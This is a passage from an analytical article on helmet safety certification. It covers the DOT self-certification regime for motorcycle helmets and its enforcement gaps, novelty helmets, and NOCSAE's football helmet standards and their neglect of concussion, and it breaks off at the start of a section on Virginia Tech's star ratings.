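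The British government took a different approach to the trade-off by planning a consumer programme that drew on COST 327. It had the research company TRL try out the tests on five ECE-approved models. TRL's *Motorcycle Helmets Test and Assessment Protocol Prove Out Final Report* describes impacts at 6, 8.5 and 9.5 m/s. The lowest speed shows whether a liner is too stiff for ordinary falls, and the highest shows whether its foam crushes completely before absorbing the impact.

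## The DOT label: self-certification, spot checks and novelty helmets

Dexter Ford and the Snell Foundation argued about which of the helmets that pass safety tests protect riders best. The DOT label raises a more basic problem because makers certify their own helmets, so a helmet can carry the label without having passed any test.

### The maker's word

The DOT label refers to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 218 (FMVSS 218). NHTSA took most of the standard's content from a 1971 American national standard, and Bendig and Wietholter write that its three main tests have changed little since 1973.

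- **Impact.** This is the drop test, with its limits of 400 g at the peak, 2 milliseconds above 200 g and 4 above 150 g.
- **Penetration.** A 3 kg metal striker falls 3 m onto the helmet and must not touch the headform.
- **Chin strap.** A machine pulls on the fastened strap with a force equal to the weight of 136 kg. The strap must hold, and may not give by more than 25 mm from its position under a light load.

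A full test takes four samples of a model, one at room temperature, one hot, one cold and one soaked in water.

American law forbids the sale of a motorcycle helmet that does not meet the federal safety standard and requires the maker or distributor to certify that it does. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-standing position that the test procedures in its standards apply to the agency's own compliance testing, so a maker may use some other method to satisfy itself that a helmet complies. Ultimate Motorcycling's *NHTSA Helmet Regulation Is A Failure* (2023), an opinion piece, complains that a maker need not even keep documents to prove that it ran any tests. NHTSA wrote in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Helmets* (2015) that makers of properly certified helmets routinely test them before sale. Both statements can be true, since careful and careless makers use the same label.

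The standard did change what makers produced. *Analysis of Motorcycle Helmet Test Data for FMVSS* (Liu, 1980) reviewed NHTSA's tests of 486 helmet models. Of the 74 tested in 1971 and 1972, before the standard, 12.2 per cent would have passed. Of the 412 tested between 1974 and 1978, 64.6 per cent passed, but more than a third still failed a standard that all of them were supposed to meet.

In most of the failures, the helmet had been chilled and the headform stayed above 200 g for more than 2 milliseconds on the second blow against the flat anvil. It never stayed there for more than 3 milliseconds, and no helmet exceeded the time limit at 150 g. Snell claims that a calibration mistake made the DOT time limits only two thirds as long as they should be. The corrected limit at 200 g would be 3 milliseconds, which every helmet in Liu's review would have met. If Snell is right, the typical failure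 of the 1970s was narrow, and buyers could learn little from it about whether the helmet was dangerous.

### Forty models a year

NHTSA said in 2015 that its compliance programme bought about 40 makes and models of helmet a year from ordinary shops, four samples of each, and paid laboratories about $2,000 a model to test them. That comes to about 160 helmets and $80,000 a year. NHTSA's filing *Motorcycle Helmets (Labeling)* (2026) covers 3.6 million helmets a year, so at the 2015 rate the laboratories would test about one in every 22,500.

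Four samples would be plenty if all helmets of a model were identical, but they are much less useful for finding faults that affect only some helmets. If one helmet in ten has a bad strap, the chance that four random samples all have good straps is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

The Scorpion EXO Covert X passed NHTSA's compliance test in 2021, but its straps came apart in four of Bendig and Wietholter's five tests. When NHTSA tested four more of the helmets in February 2023, two failed. If half of all Covert X helmets were faulty, four in a row would pass only one time in sixteen, so either the 2021 result was luck or the straps got worse afterwards. The Bilt Vertex also passed a compliance test, but its maker recalled it in January 2023 over its straps and its resistance to penetration. Yet its straps held in all five of the researchers' tests. Bendig and Wietholter chose their six models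 partly because they had passed compliance tests, and makers have now recalled two of them.

Checks after sale are also slow. The Micro DOT Helmet Company switched to a new manufacturer in 2020. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E040* (2025), the agency tested helmets made in 2021 and 2022, the company tested some from 2024, and all of them failed the penetration test. The company filed its recall report in June 2025 and believed the fault went back to the first imports of 2021, so riders could have been buying these helmets for four years.

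In 1994 NHTSA expanded its test programme to try to check far more of the market, because consumers and police were asking how to tell good helmets from bad. It could not afford to test every model under all four conditions and struggled to find every helmet on sale, and critics called the results incomplete. The worst helmets stopped the headform so violently that laboratories feared damage to their instruments, and some refused to test those helmets. NHTSA later judged the programme unsustainable and saw no drop in the sale or use of bad helmets as a result.

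### Four in ten

Critics of the DOT label most often quote the failure rate in NHTSA's test reports. RideApart's *DOT Helmet Failure Rate Increases To 43 Percent* counts 167 helmets tested from 2014 to 2019. Of these, 105 failed on labelling and 72, or 43.1 per cent, failed on performance. Ultimate Motorcycling extended its own count to 2022 and found a failure rate of nearly four in ten.

The labelling failures can be trivial. A December 2025 test report on a Bell Qualifier listed one failure, an incomplete label of instructions to the purchaser (NHTSA, 2025). The performance failures are more serious, but they would show that four in ten DOT helmets on sale are substandard only if NHTSA had chosen the models at random.

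The agency probably did not choose the helmets at random. Its compliance office says only that it selects test specimens annually. The rule on *Investigation priorities* in the Code of Federal Regulations lists earlier test results, accident data, engineering analysis, consumer complaints and market share. The rule does not expressly cover which helmets to test, but an agency with money to test 40 models has good reason to use the same criteria. Most of them would lead it to test helmets it already suspected, and the failure rate would then be higher than in the market as a whole. Bendig and Wietholter call the helmets tested in February 2023 a random sample, but they may mean only that the agency picked four Covert X helmets at random.

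The rate is therefore a poor estimate of the market's quality, and its yearly changes mean little. RideApart reports a rise to 60 per cent in 2018, but with about 28 helmets a year, chance alone can easily move the figure by ten points. The count of failures is more useful because it doesn't depend on how NHTSA chose the sample. In six years, 72 helmets sold with a DOT label failed a performance test, and RideApart found only 12 recalls over the same period. Ultimate Motorcycling describes a model that failed the impact test in all four conditions in 2021. Two years later, NHTSA still listed it as "under review", with no recall.

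An Ultimate Motorcycling article proposes that the government accept ECE, Snell and racing certificates in place of the DOT label, since an outside laboratory must test those helmets before sale. This would address the problem of makers who never test their helmets. But ECE 22-05, one of the standards on the article's list, lacks the DOT test's second blow to the same spot, so the article is wrong to assume that the other standards are at least as strict in every respect.

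### Helmets that disclaim protection

A maker can also avoid the standard by denying that its product is protective. Shops sell "novelty" helmets to motorcyclists under names such as "brain buckets" and "loophole lids". They look like small motorcycle helmets but have a thin comfort lining, or nothing, where the crushable foam should be. Many carry a warning that they are not safety equipment or not for highway use. When NHTSA tested some against FMVSS 218, they failed all or nearly all of the performance requirements.

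Many riders wear them because of helmet laws. In 2011, observers for NHTSA recorded what motorcyclists had on their heads.

| | States where all riders must wear helmets | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Helmet that appeared to comply | 84% | 50% |
| Novelty helmet | 12% | 5% |
| No helmet | 4% | 45% |

Where the law required a helmet, far fewer riders went bareheaded, but more than twice as many wore a novelty helmet. Some chose one for its look, comfort or lower price, and some probably believed it would protect them. Others were protesting the law, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials.

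Most of these state laws require a helmet that meets FMVSS 218, so a rider with a novelty helmet needed a DOT label to appear compliant. Until 2013 the official label was just those three letters, and copies were cheap and easy to find. Some sellers claimed that the letters on theirs stood for "Doing Our Thing". A rider stopped by the police could claim in court to have believed that the helmet was certified. To prove otherwise, the state might need laboratory results for that model, which usually didn't exist unless NHTSA had already tested it. Police officers told the agency that they had lost such cases, and many stopped writing tickets.

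In 2011 NHTSA changed the label. Helmets made after 13 May 2013 must also show the words "FMVSS No. 218" and "CERTIFIED", the name of the maker or brand, and the model. This makes a generic sticker harder to pass off as genuine. But no rule limits the age of a rider's helmet, so anyone with an old-style sticker can say the helmet was made before the new label was required. NHTSA expected the new label to persuade only 5 to 10 per cent of people who wear novelty helmets in states with full helmet laws to switch to certified ones.

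In 2012, Congress extended federal safety law to any motorcycle helmet sold for road use with the "apparent purpose" of protecting the rider, whatever the maker's disclaimer says. NHTSA concluded that novelty helmets had been illegal to make, import or sell all along. To show how weak the makers' defence was, it gave the example of a company selling "novelty seat belts" for display only.

### A pin, a calliper and a force gauge

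NHTSA still needed a way for police officers to recognise a bad helmet without a laboratory test, so in May 2015 it proposed three measurements near the crown.

1. Push a pin through the liner to the shell. The liner must be at least 19 mm thick.
2. Measure the liner and shell together with a calliper. They must be at least 25 mm thick.
3. Press on the liner with a probe about as wide as a pencil, using no more force than a thumb can easily apply. If the liner dents by 2 mm, it is too soft to absorb a blow.

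A helmet that failed any of these would count as non-compliant, but one that passed them all would still have to meet the full standard. The tools would cost a police department about $265.

NHTSA based the thresholds on measurements of 30 helmets sold in 2009 and 2010. The certified helmets had at least 25 mm of liner, and the novelty helmets had less than 15 mm or none, so a 19 mm threshold separated the two groups with a margin on each side. Simple physics gives a similar figure. A liner that holds the head at a constant 200 g needs about 9 mm to stop it from 6 m/s. The DOT test hits the same spot twice, which takes about 18 mm, and real foam can't compress to zero thickness. A much thinner liner would have to stop the head more abruptly and would exceed the time limits.

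The agency predicted that 5 to 10 per cent of novelty helmet wearers in states with full helmet laws would switch to compliant helmets to avoid a fine, which would save 12 to 48 lives a year. It offered no strong evidence for that percentage and said the riders' behaviour was difficult to predict. It estimated that 235 to 481 lives a year would be saved if all of them switched.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 30 May 2025, ten years after publishing it (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 218; Motorcycle Helmets; Withdrawal*, 2025). NHTSA had received 343 comments, mostly from individuals who objected to helmet laws or to regulation in general and seldom discussed the measurements. A motorcycle trade group, a helmet maker and nearly all the safety organisations supported the plan, some with reservations. Many commenters feared that a minimum thickness would hold back new materials.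 NHTSA had foreseen this objection and offered makers a way to prove that a thinner helmet could pass the full tests. One police organisation warned that using the tools might put officers at risk.

NHTSA said it withdrew because it doubted the tools and the feasibility of the criteria. It said it would train officers to identify novelty helmets, inform the public through its website, and consider new test methods. The 2012 law still applies, but police have no official measurement to rely on in court.

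### Injured riders in Baltimore

The best evidence that the DOT standard matters in real crashes comes from a study, reported by NHTSA, at the R Adams Cowley Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. Between January 2007 and May 2008, the center admitted 517 injured motorcycle drivers, and 244 of them let researchers photograph their helmets. The researchers classified the helmets as certified or novelty, then looked up the drivers' injuries in hospital, police and autopsy records.

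| | Certified helmet | Novelty helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 194 | 50 |
| Any head injury | 37 (19%) | 28 (56%) |
| Worst head injury AIS 3 or higher | 12% | 28% |

The gap of 37 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 22 to 52 points. Riskier riding by the novelty group is also a less likely explanation because, according to NHTSA, the certified group's crashes were at least as severe.

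The study does not show how much a certified helmet reduces a rider's risk. It included only people the centre admitted, so it missed those who died at the scene and those who walked away. It also left out more than half of the patients because the researchers had no photographs of their helmets. NHTSA warned against treating the rates as the helmets' true effectiveness, because the sample was small and nobody knew how many riders on the same roads wore each kind. Riders who choose novelty helmets may also differ from other riders in age, speed or drinking. If more riders in novelty helmets die before they reach hospital, leaving out those deaths probably makes the gap between the two kinds of helmet look smaller than it is.

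NHTSA's estimate that helmets prevent 37 per cent of deaths has a stronger design because it compares two people on the same motorcycle in the same crash, where at least one of them died. But the crash records did not distinguish novelty helmets from certified ones, and the agency thinks this made certified helmets look less effective than they are.

Together, these studies support wearing a helmet, and specifically one built to the federal standard. A buyer can't use them to choose between two certified helmets, because the Baltimore researchers put all certified helmets in one group. That group presumably included some that would have failed a compliance test, since the researchers classified helmets by appearance and did no impact tests. The group as a whole still did much better than the novelty group. A helmet that exceeds a time limit by half a millisecond and one with no foam liner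 both fail FMVSS 218, but the second is far more dangerous. A pass or fail result is therefore good for separating real helmets from imitations, but much less informative about helmets that narrowly pass or fail.

### Snell's second test

Snell checks certified helmets differently because it owns its label. Its 2014 standard, reproduced in webBikeWorld's *Snell M2015 Standard* (2014), makes certification conditional on random testing of samples from dealers and distributors.

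M2015 was almost identical to M2010 except in how the foundation carried out these checks. The first test of a shop sample uses the same impact speeds as the original certification. If the sample fails, the laboratory tests three more at slightly lower speeds, with the same limit on peak g. In the 2025 standard, the lower speed on the flat anvil reduces the impact energy by about 7 per cent. Each helmet carries a code for its original test series, so technicians can repeat the set-up and compare the helmet with a sample the foundation has kept.

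The retest allows for measurement error, but it also lets a model fall slightly below the standard and keep its label. The foundation seems to accept this, since it aims to identify helmets that "definitely have ceased to meet" the standard. Riders lose little protection, because a helmet with a badly made liner would still fail with a 7 per cent margin, and the prospect of further tests gives the maker a reason to stay careful.

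Snell also tests more helmets, at least 3,000 a year compared with NHTSA's 160 in 2015, though Snell's figure is not limited to samples from shops. Snell can stop supplying the labels that makers need, while NHTSA may have to build a legal case. Most of these advantages depend on makers choosing to take part. A company that sells novelty helmets, or never tests its DOT ones, will not submit them to Snell, so market sampling by a voluntary certifier does least for the buyers of the worst helmets.

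### The 2026 tests

NHTSA has also been researching the tests themselves. In April 2026 it published the study by Bendig and Wietholter, part of a programme that began in 2013. They tried out revised versions of the impact and strap tests, along with four tests that other standards include but FMVSS 218 lacks. They mainly wanted to see whether a laboratory could run the tests and get the same result each time.

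On the whole, repeated tests gave consistent results. In the impact tests, the spread in peak g stayed below 8.5 per cent of the average for every model and every blow. Earlier work by NHTSA found that helmets passed and failed at similar rates on the old and new headforms, so changing the headform may affect the exact reading more than whether a helmet passes.

All the models in the study had already passed compliance tests, so its results can't be used to estimate the failure rate among helmets on sale. The study also didn't compare any of its results with injuries. It is more useful for showing what the current standard leaves out.

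FMVSS 218 has no test of the chin bar, the part of a full-face helmet that crosses the jaw. The researchers used a British test, in which a 5 kg striker hits the bar at 7 m/s and may not decelerate at more than 300 g. Three models gave readings between 102 and 151 g. The Scorpion EXO Covert X gave between 225 and 304 g, and its removable chin bar had a sticker that read "Does not protect chin from impacts." The researchers noticed the warning only after they had started testing. A buyer could easily miss it too, and the DOT label on the back of the helmet wouldn't alert them, because DOT certification doesn't cover chin protection.

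Another test checked whether the helmet would roll off the headform when a falling 10 kg weight jerked the back of it upwards. All fifteen Schuberth M1 Pro helmets stayed on, as did fourteen of the fifteen Shark Street Draks.

Bendig and Wietholter also drove a pointed punch into the face shield, following a European procedure except that they let the punch travel as far as the headform. The European procedure stops the punch at least 5 mm short of the face, so it can't detect a hit. The Street Drak has goggles in place of a full shield, and the punch went through them and struck the headform in all fifteen tests. All fifteen helmets still met the European criterion, which forbids only sharp splinters.

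## Football helmets: a standard that targeted skull fracture and left out concussion

For almost forty years, the only impact limit in the standard for American football helmets was meant to prevent skull fractures and deaths. The standard had no limit for concussion, a brain injury that typically causes confusion, disorientation and nausea and seldom kills. Many parents and coaches nevertheless believed that a certified helmet protected players from concussion.

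### A headform with rubber skin

The standard belongs to the National Operating Committee on Standards for Athletic Equipment (NOCSAE), a non-profit organisation formed in response to a peak in football deaths. NOCSAE's *History* says 36 high school and college players died of head and neck injuries in 1968. *Annual Survey of Football Injury Research* (Kucera, Colgate and Cantu, 2026) lists 35 deaths that year, even though it covers injuries of all kinds and includes children's leagues and professionals, so the two counts don't quite agree. *Protecting and Promoting the Health of NFL Players* (Deubert, Cohen and Fernandez Lynch) dates NOCSAE's founding to 1969. Representatives of colleges, high schools and sporting goods makers attended its first formal planning meeting in Kansas City in April 1970.

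Other American standards bodies were already working on a football helmet test, but an argument over headforms had slowed them. They favoured a hollow metal headform designed for testing crash helmets, which only have to work once. A football helmet must be ready for another blow within seconds and last for several seasons. Voigt Hodgson of Wayne State University, NOCSAE's first chief investigator, wanted a headform that responded like a human head. His team built a solid one with a glycerine-filled cavity in place of the brain and a skin of urethane rubber.

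In the drop test that Hodgson's team developed, the helmeted headform falls onto a firm rubber pad. In the longest drop, 60 inches (1.5 m), it lands at 5.46 m/s, a little slower than in the DOT test on the flat anvil. NOCSAE published the first version of the standard in 1973. The 2024 version, *Standard Performance Specification for Newly Manufactured Football Helmets*, requires two impacts at this speed on each of six named spots on the helmet and on a seventh that the laboratory picks. Technicians then warm the helmet to about 39 °C and test it again on the spot where it did worst.

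### How the Severity Index scores a blow

NOCSAE limits a score called the Severity Index (SI) instead of peak g. NOCSAE's *Standard Test Method and Equipment Used in Evaluating the Performance Characteristics* (2024) defines it as

SI = ∫ *A*^2.5 d*t*,

where *A* is the headform's acceleration in g at each instant and *t* is the time in seconds. The sum ends when the acceleration has fallen back below 4 g. The HIC has the same exponent but covers only the worst stretch of the recording, while the SI adds up the whole blow.

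Because of the exponent, a short, high deceleration raises the score far more than a long, low one. One millisecond at 200 g adds 566 points, as much as 32 milliseconds at 50 g. Suppose two helmets each stop the headform from 5.46 m/s at a constant deceleration. The first takes 2.8 milliseconds at 200 g and scores about 1,570, while the second takes twice as long at 100 g and scores about 560.

A helmet fails if any blow scores more than 1,200. *As Injuries Rise, Scant Oversight of Helmet Safety* (Schwarz, 2010), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the limit was 1,500 until 1998. For a constant deceleration in the 60-inch drop, the old limit corresponds to about 194 g and the new one to about 167 g. NOCSAE officials told Schwarz that they had lowered the limit because new helmets were passing easily, so the change can't have forced makers to improve much. Helmets made before 1997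 could stay in use under the old limit, and players were still wearing about 70,000 of them in 2010.

### Why fewer players died

Deaths from football injuries fell steeply in the 1970s and never returned to their earlier level. The averages below come from the yearly totals in Kucera and colleagues' survey, which NOCSAE helps fund.

| Period | What changed | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1972 | | 25.4 |
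| 1973–1975 | NOCSAE publishes its standard | 11.7 |
| 1976–1979 | Rules ban leading with the head; colleges require certified helmets from 1978 | 9.3 |
| 1980–1989 | High schools require certified helmets | 7.3 |
| 1990–2015 | | 4.5 |
| 2016–2025 | | 2.7 |

More than half of the fall in deaths came before 1976, which makes it hard to credit certification for most of it. Deaths dropped from 22 in 1972 to 9 in 1973, when few players could have been wearing helmets built to the new standard. Makers may have improved their designs before the standard came out. Athletic Business' *Helmet Manufacturers Collaborate to Meet New NOCSAE Standard* (1978) credits NOCSAE with seven years of influence on design and a 51 per cent fall in deaths. But most of the helmets in use in the mid-1970s were probably old ones, and when one of the largest firms that refurbish used helmets put its customers' helmets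 through NOCSAE's drop test in 1975, 84 per cent failed.

The 1976 rule banned players from making first contact with the head or face when blocking or tackling. Coaches had long complained that players used the helmet as a weapon, and a helmet that protects the skull well makes this easier.

Comparing deaths from brain and neck injuries is a rough way to separate the effect of the helmet from that of the rule change, because NOCSAE's drop test doesn't measure risk to the neck. Between 1966–1975 and 1976–1985, deaths from brain injuries fell from 155 to 65 (58 per cent), while deaths from neck injuries fell from 37 to 13 (65 per cent). If certified helmets had been the main cause, brain deaths should have fallen much faster than neck deaths. The rule change, better coaching and better medical care could have reduced both. But the ban on leading with the head may have protected necks more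 than brains, so helmets could still have contributed substantially to the fall in brain deaths.

The best evidence that the standard helped reduce deaths is that skull fractures, the injury its test was built around, have essentially disappeared from football, as Schwarz reported. Kucera and colleagues write that the standard "likely contributed" to the fall in deaths, and NOCSAE itself also credits rules, coaching and medicine. Nonfatal injuries seem to have become rarer too. *Influence of Long-Term Use of American Football Helmets on Concussion Risk* (Zhang, Mitsui and colleagues, 2024) cites a fall in severe injuries from 4.25 to 0.68 per cent. The units must be wrong, because 4.25 per cent of a million high school players would be more than 40,000 severe injuries a year. Rates per 100,000 players are more plausible, and the fall is 84 per cent either way.

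Most of the remaining deaths involve bleeding. *Catastrophic Head Injuries in High School and College Football Players* reviews 94 severe head injuries between 1989 and 2002, when certified helmets were already compulsory. In 85 of them, the player had a subdural haematoma, a pool of blood between the brain and the skull. According to NOCSAE's test method, this injury is a primary cause of death and has no known tolerable limit. So the standard did not fully cover even the fatal injuries it was meant to prevent.

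### What a pass said about concussion

Beth Sparks, whose 11-year-old son played in Oklahoma, told Schwarz that she took the words "MEETS NOCSAE STANDARD" on his helmet to mean that the standard covered concussions. Grant Teaff, who represented football coaches on NOCSAE's board, thought a helmet that protected against skull fracture obviously protected against concussion too.

A helmet could evidently pass the drop test by a wide margin and still let through the accelerations at which players were concussed. A helmet that stopped the headform at a steady 100 g would score less than half the SI limit in the longest drop. Zhang and colleagues cite reconstructions of concussions in professional football in which the average acceleration was 94 g. The reconstructions used a different dummy head, so the comparison is approximate. The drop test also did not account for rotation of the head, which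 many researchers consider a major cause of concussion.

Football players take far more moderate blows than severe ones. Schwarz wrote that a helmet may encounter potentially concussive forces hundreds of times a season. A stiff liner cushions these moderate blows worst, and NOCSAE had no separate limit for them until 2011.

In 1978, *Athletic Business* described how a helmet maker's representative who had played college football let someone drop an eight-pound weight on his helmeted head from increasing heights. At 42 inches he felt the shell bottom out against his head, and he stopped. He had a stiff neck and headaches for two days. He concluded that NOCSAE's 60-inch drops must be very severe, and the industry committee that heard this saw no reason to make the test harder. The committee could equally have concluded that a helmeted player can be hurt by impacts much milder than those in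 the test.

NOCSAE writes that concussions fell after the standard came in, but gives no figures. Schwarz reported that concussion rates had risen since 1980. Both claims are hard to check, because players hide many concussions and growing awareness pushes up the number doctors record. NOCSAE now requires a warning on the outside of every helmet that helmets "cannot prevent concussion/brain injury", but a parent may take the certification mark near it to mean that they can.

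### The argument for leaving the standard alone

Mike Oliver, NOCSAE's executive director, defended the standard to Schwarz in 2010. He said that one has to be cautious about changing something that has worked well for many years. He asked whether it would be worth preventing 15,000 concussions if the new standard also allowed one skull fracture, or preventing 5,000 if it allowed one subdural haematoma. He argued that NOCSAE had to be "really sure" a change would not make something else worse, though he didn't claim that his numbers reflected the real trade-off.

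NOCSAE later gave Deubert and colleagues three more reasons. It said that nobody had a helmet standard specific to concussion, that scientists did not agree on the level of impact at which a helmet should fail, and that an ethical standard had to rest on consensus science, be feasible and effective, and create no new risk. In a separate statement, NOCSAE said that a concussion standard would need substantial evidence that it would reduce concussions, and warned that relying on any single number could give athletes a false sense of security.

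Oliver's worry and Snell's case for stiff liners rest on the same sound physics. If NOCSAE had replaced its severe drop test with a mild one, makers could have sold softer helmets that felt better in ordinary play but bottomed out in rare, severe collisions. NOCSAE could have avoided this by keeping the severe test and adding a mild one, so that a helmet had to pass both.

In February 2011, four months after Schwarz's article, NOCSAE adopted a new limit for a drop at 3.46 m/s, equivalent to a fall of 24 inches. The score may not exceed 300, which corresponds to a constant 90 g. NOCSAE's *ND002 Historical Versions* gives January 2015 as the effective date. Makers could still meet the new limit by giving up protection against blows harder than any in the test, so Oliver's risk remained. If that risk was large, deaths should have risen, but they fell from 49 in 2006–2015 to 27 in 2016–2025.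 Stricter rules on contact and the disrupted season of 2020 probably account for some of that fall, and with so few deaths a small harm could go unnoticed.

The lack of an agreed threshold is a weaker reason for leaving concussion out of the standard than it sounds. Blaine Hoshizaki, who studies head impacts at the University of Ottawa, had lobbied NOCSAE for a stronger standard, and NOCSAE answered that it didn't know the thresholds. Hoshizaki told Schwarz that this was no excuse for doing nothing, since "less angular acceleration is better than more". A pass mark does need a number, but NOCSAE had chosen its number in 1998 by looking at what new helmets could already do, without waiting for scientists to agree on the difference between 1,500 and 1,200. A graded score, such as the star ratings Virginia Tech introduced in 2011, can reward each reduction without a threshold.

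Oliver's comparison also treats concussions and deaths as separate, but preventing a concussion might sometimes prevent a death. Schwarz attributed the three or four deaths a year among players under 18 to blows received before an earlier concussion had healed. That is probably too broad, since Kucera and colleagues mention earlier concussions or symptoms in only some of the cases they collected.

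NOCSAE's demand for proof that a change would reduce concussions has held up better. Many teams now put soft covers over their helmets in practice to absorb more of each blow. Kucera and colleagues cite a 2025 study of high school players that found no difference in practice concussion rates between those who wore the covers and those who didn't. They also cite a study in which concussions in practice fell by 57 per cent after a state limited full-contact sessions. Zhang and colleagues see no clear evidence that the helmets themselves reduce concussion, but *How Shell Add-On Products Influence Varsity Football Helmet Performance?* cites several studies in which models that did better in laboratory tests had lower concussion rates on the field.

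None of this would have justified doing nothing until 2011. Oliver's argument could be used against any change to a helmet, because any change might in principle allow one more fatal injury. NOCSAE offered no estimate of how likely that was. The same uncertainty applied to the existing helmets, whose stiffness might have been causing concussions every week.

### Who sits on the board and who pays

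In 2010 NOCSAE's board had 16 members. Five represented the helmet industry, six were doctors, and the rest were athletic trainers, equipment managers and a coach. Most of NOCSAE's budget of about $1.7 million came from manufacturers, which pay for a licence to put its mark on their products. The board has since added the national bodies for high school and college sport, and four seats now belong to manufacturing interests, including refurbishers.

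Schwarz's article shows how this arrangement could obscure who was responsible. Art Chou, who was both a vice president of the helmet maker Rawlings and a member of the NOCSAE board, said that his company did not make standards and built equipment to the standards it was given.

Oliver denied that the companies had undue influence, as did Robert Cantu, a neurosurgeon and NOCSAE vice president, though Cantu also said the organisation had been "asleep at the switch". He thought the board worried as much about lawsuits as about children's safety. Announcing a better standard would imply that millions of existing helmets weren't safe. The old standard also helped helmet makers in court. NOCSAE's technical director, Dave Halstead, had testified in 42 lawsuits over head injuries, and the main defence, usually successful, was that the helmet had met the standard. A certificate that protects makers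 from liability gives them a reason to resist changes to the standard, even if nobody on the board acts in bad faith.

The federal government has left football helmet standards to NOCSAE. In 1980 the Consumer Product Safety Commission refused a petition to regulate the helmets, citing the voluntary standards and a fall in injuries. A 2011 Senate bill that would have ordered the commission to write a standard never became law. In practice the NOCSAE standard is compulsory, because the professional league, colleges, high schools and the main youth leagues require it.

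Certification of football helmets has become stricter. Makers certified their own helmets until 2015, when NOCSAE began to require certification by an accredited outside body and chose the Safety Equipment Institute (SEI). SEI audits makers every year and tests samples of their products. SEI's *NOCSAE DOC (ND) 002-17 Newly Manufactured Football Helmets* lists a fee of $1,367.40 to test four helmets in each size of a model. Makers of DOT motorcycle helmets can still sell them without outside certification.

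Used helmets are harder to control. In 2010 only 10 to 20 per cent of players of high school age or younger wore a new helmet. The rest wore used ones, which refurbishers were supposed to inspect and recertify. This included drop-testing a random sample of about 3 per cent. That summer two firms skipped the drop tests and sent the helmets back to schools. The head of the refurbishers' association found out only because an athletic trainer complained to him at a trade show. NOCSAE recovered the helmets and ended the firms' licences. That autumn about half a million young players wore helmets that had missed the check entirely.

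### The ram test

In June 2014 NOCSAE proposed a second kind of test to measure head rotation. A laboratory mounts the helmeted headform on a flexible neck and strikes it at 6 m/s with an air-driven ram (a linear impactor). The headform can turn freely after the blow, and some of the blows are off-centre. For a medium headform, rotational acceleration, or how abruptly the head starts to spin, may not exceed 6,000 radians per second squared (rad/s²). Kucera and colleagues date this requirement to June 2018, but the standard's revision log shows that NOCSAE postponed it three times, finally to November 2019.

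The limit is lenient if its purpose is to prevent concussion. In the reconstructions that Zhang and colleagues cite, the concussed players' rotational accelerations averaged 6,432 rad/s², with a standard deviation of 1,813. If the values followed a bell curve, about four in ten of those concussions happened below the limit of 6,000. NOCSAE's *Football Standards* makes a suitably modest claim for the ram test, saying only that "it is believed" that compliance will improve headgear.

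NOCSAE also allows makers more room for error on the newer limits. For the 1,200 SI limit, a maker whose production is under documented control must show a margin of at least three standard deviations. If readings follow a bell curve, no more than about one helmet in 740 should exceed the limit. For the 300 SI limit on gentler blows, the margin is 1.5 standard deviations, which would allow about one in fifteen. The rotational limit is exempt from the rule, so test samples must pass, but the maker need not show any margin for the rest of its production. NOCSAE reserves the strictest level for failures that could cause death or "grave and irreversible injury". This is consistent with Oliver's priorities, and it makes a certificate better evidence about fatal blows than about milder ones.

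### Helmets for children

For decades NOCSAE's standard did not distinguish by age. Helmets for small children and for professionals differed mainly in size, though *Head Impact Exposure in Youth Football* describes youth helmets as "remarkably similar" to adult ones in size as well as in mass and materials. One reason was that researchers had put sensors in college players' helmets but had hardly measured children's impacts. That study was an early attempt to measure them, and it followed only seven young players.

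Cantu explained in NOCSAE (2025) that children playing football run more slowly than adults and get hit less hard, but fall to the ground more often, and their heads are large in proportion to their bodies. A liner stiff enough for a collision between adults may hardly compress under the weaker impacts children take, and a heavy helmet is more of a burden on a child's neck.

At first, the ram test did little for them. In January 2017, before the test took effect, NOCSAE dropped the rotational limit for the small and large headforms, which left the smallest helmets without one. Makers could also label a helmet "Youth" and have it struck at 5 m/s instead of 6, which reduced the impact energy by 31 per cent.

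A NOCSAE task force decided in 2010–2011 that a separate youth standard was feasible. In 2017 the organisation committed $493,000 to two studies. One, at Virginia Tech, analysed more than 6,000 impacts among 49 players aged 10 to 14. The other, led by Hoshizaki, examined 60 games played by children aged 5 to 9. NOCSAE finalised the standard in February 2025 and set an effective date of March 2027, then postponed it to September 2027, more than 15 years after the task force's decision. NSGA's *NOCSAE Extends Youth Football Helmet Standard Implementation* (2025), from a sporting goods trade association, mentions concerns that manufacturers needed more time.

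NOCSAE's *Standard Performance Specification for Newly Manufactured Youth Football Helmets* (2026) keeps the adult SI limits and drop speeds, but requires one blow instead of two at the top speed in each place. Most of the changes are in the other requirements. A helmet for the small headform may weigh no more than 3.5 pounds (1.59 kg) with its face mask and accessories. The ram is lighter and strikes at 5 m/s, and rotational acceleration on the small headform may not exceed 5,000 rad/s².

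An earlier draft set that last limit at 2,000. NOCSAE raised it in July 2022, on the advice of its scientific committee and after a laboratory tested youth helmets already on the market. Testing current models was reasonable, because a limit that no maker can meet is useless, but it meant that existing products helped determine the pass mark, as they had in 1998, despite NOCSAE's insistence that the threshold must come from science.

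NOCSAE tells parents that the risks in youth football "differ significantly" from those in the adult game, and also that the adult standard "works very well" for children. Both can be true if the new standard is only a modest improvement. Given Cantu's remark about lawsuits, we would also expect NOCSAE to reassure parents, because children will keep wearing the old helmets for years.

By August 2026 SEI had certified seven youth models, according to NSGA's *NOCSAE Summer 2026 Meeting Recap* (2026). SGB Media reported that Riddell, one of the two largest makers, had three ready for that autumn's season. From September 2027 every newly made youth helmet must comply, but leagues will decide whether players have to wear a compliant one. The maker Schutt Sports tells customers in *What are the new NOCSAE youth football helmet standards?* that existing helmets above the weight limit may stay in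 use after that date. NOCSAE's rules for recertifying used youth helmets under the new standard are still a proposal, due for another vote in July 2027.

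## Virginia Tech's star ratings: a graded score in place of pass or fail

In May 2011, three months after NOCSAE adopted its first limit for milder blows, engineers at Virginia Tech published a method for grading football helmets by how well they should prevent concussions. They test helmets that have passed certification and give each model up to five stars. A parent can use the stars to choose between two certified helmets, which a certification label doesn't allow. The grades' accuracy depends on the engineers' predictions, and researchers have since compared some of those predictions with concussions in real players.

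### How the lab calculates a score

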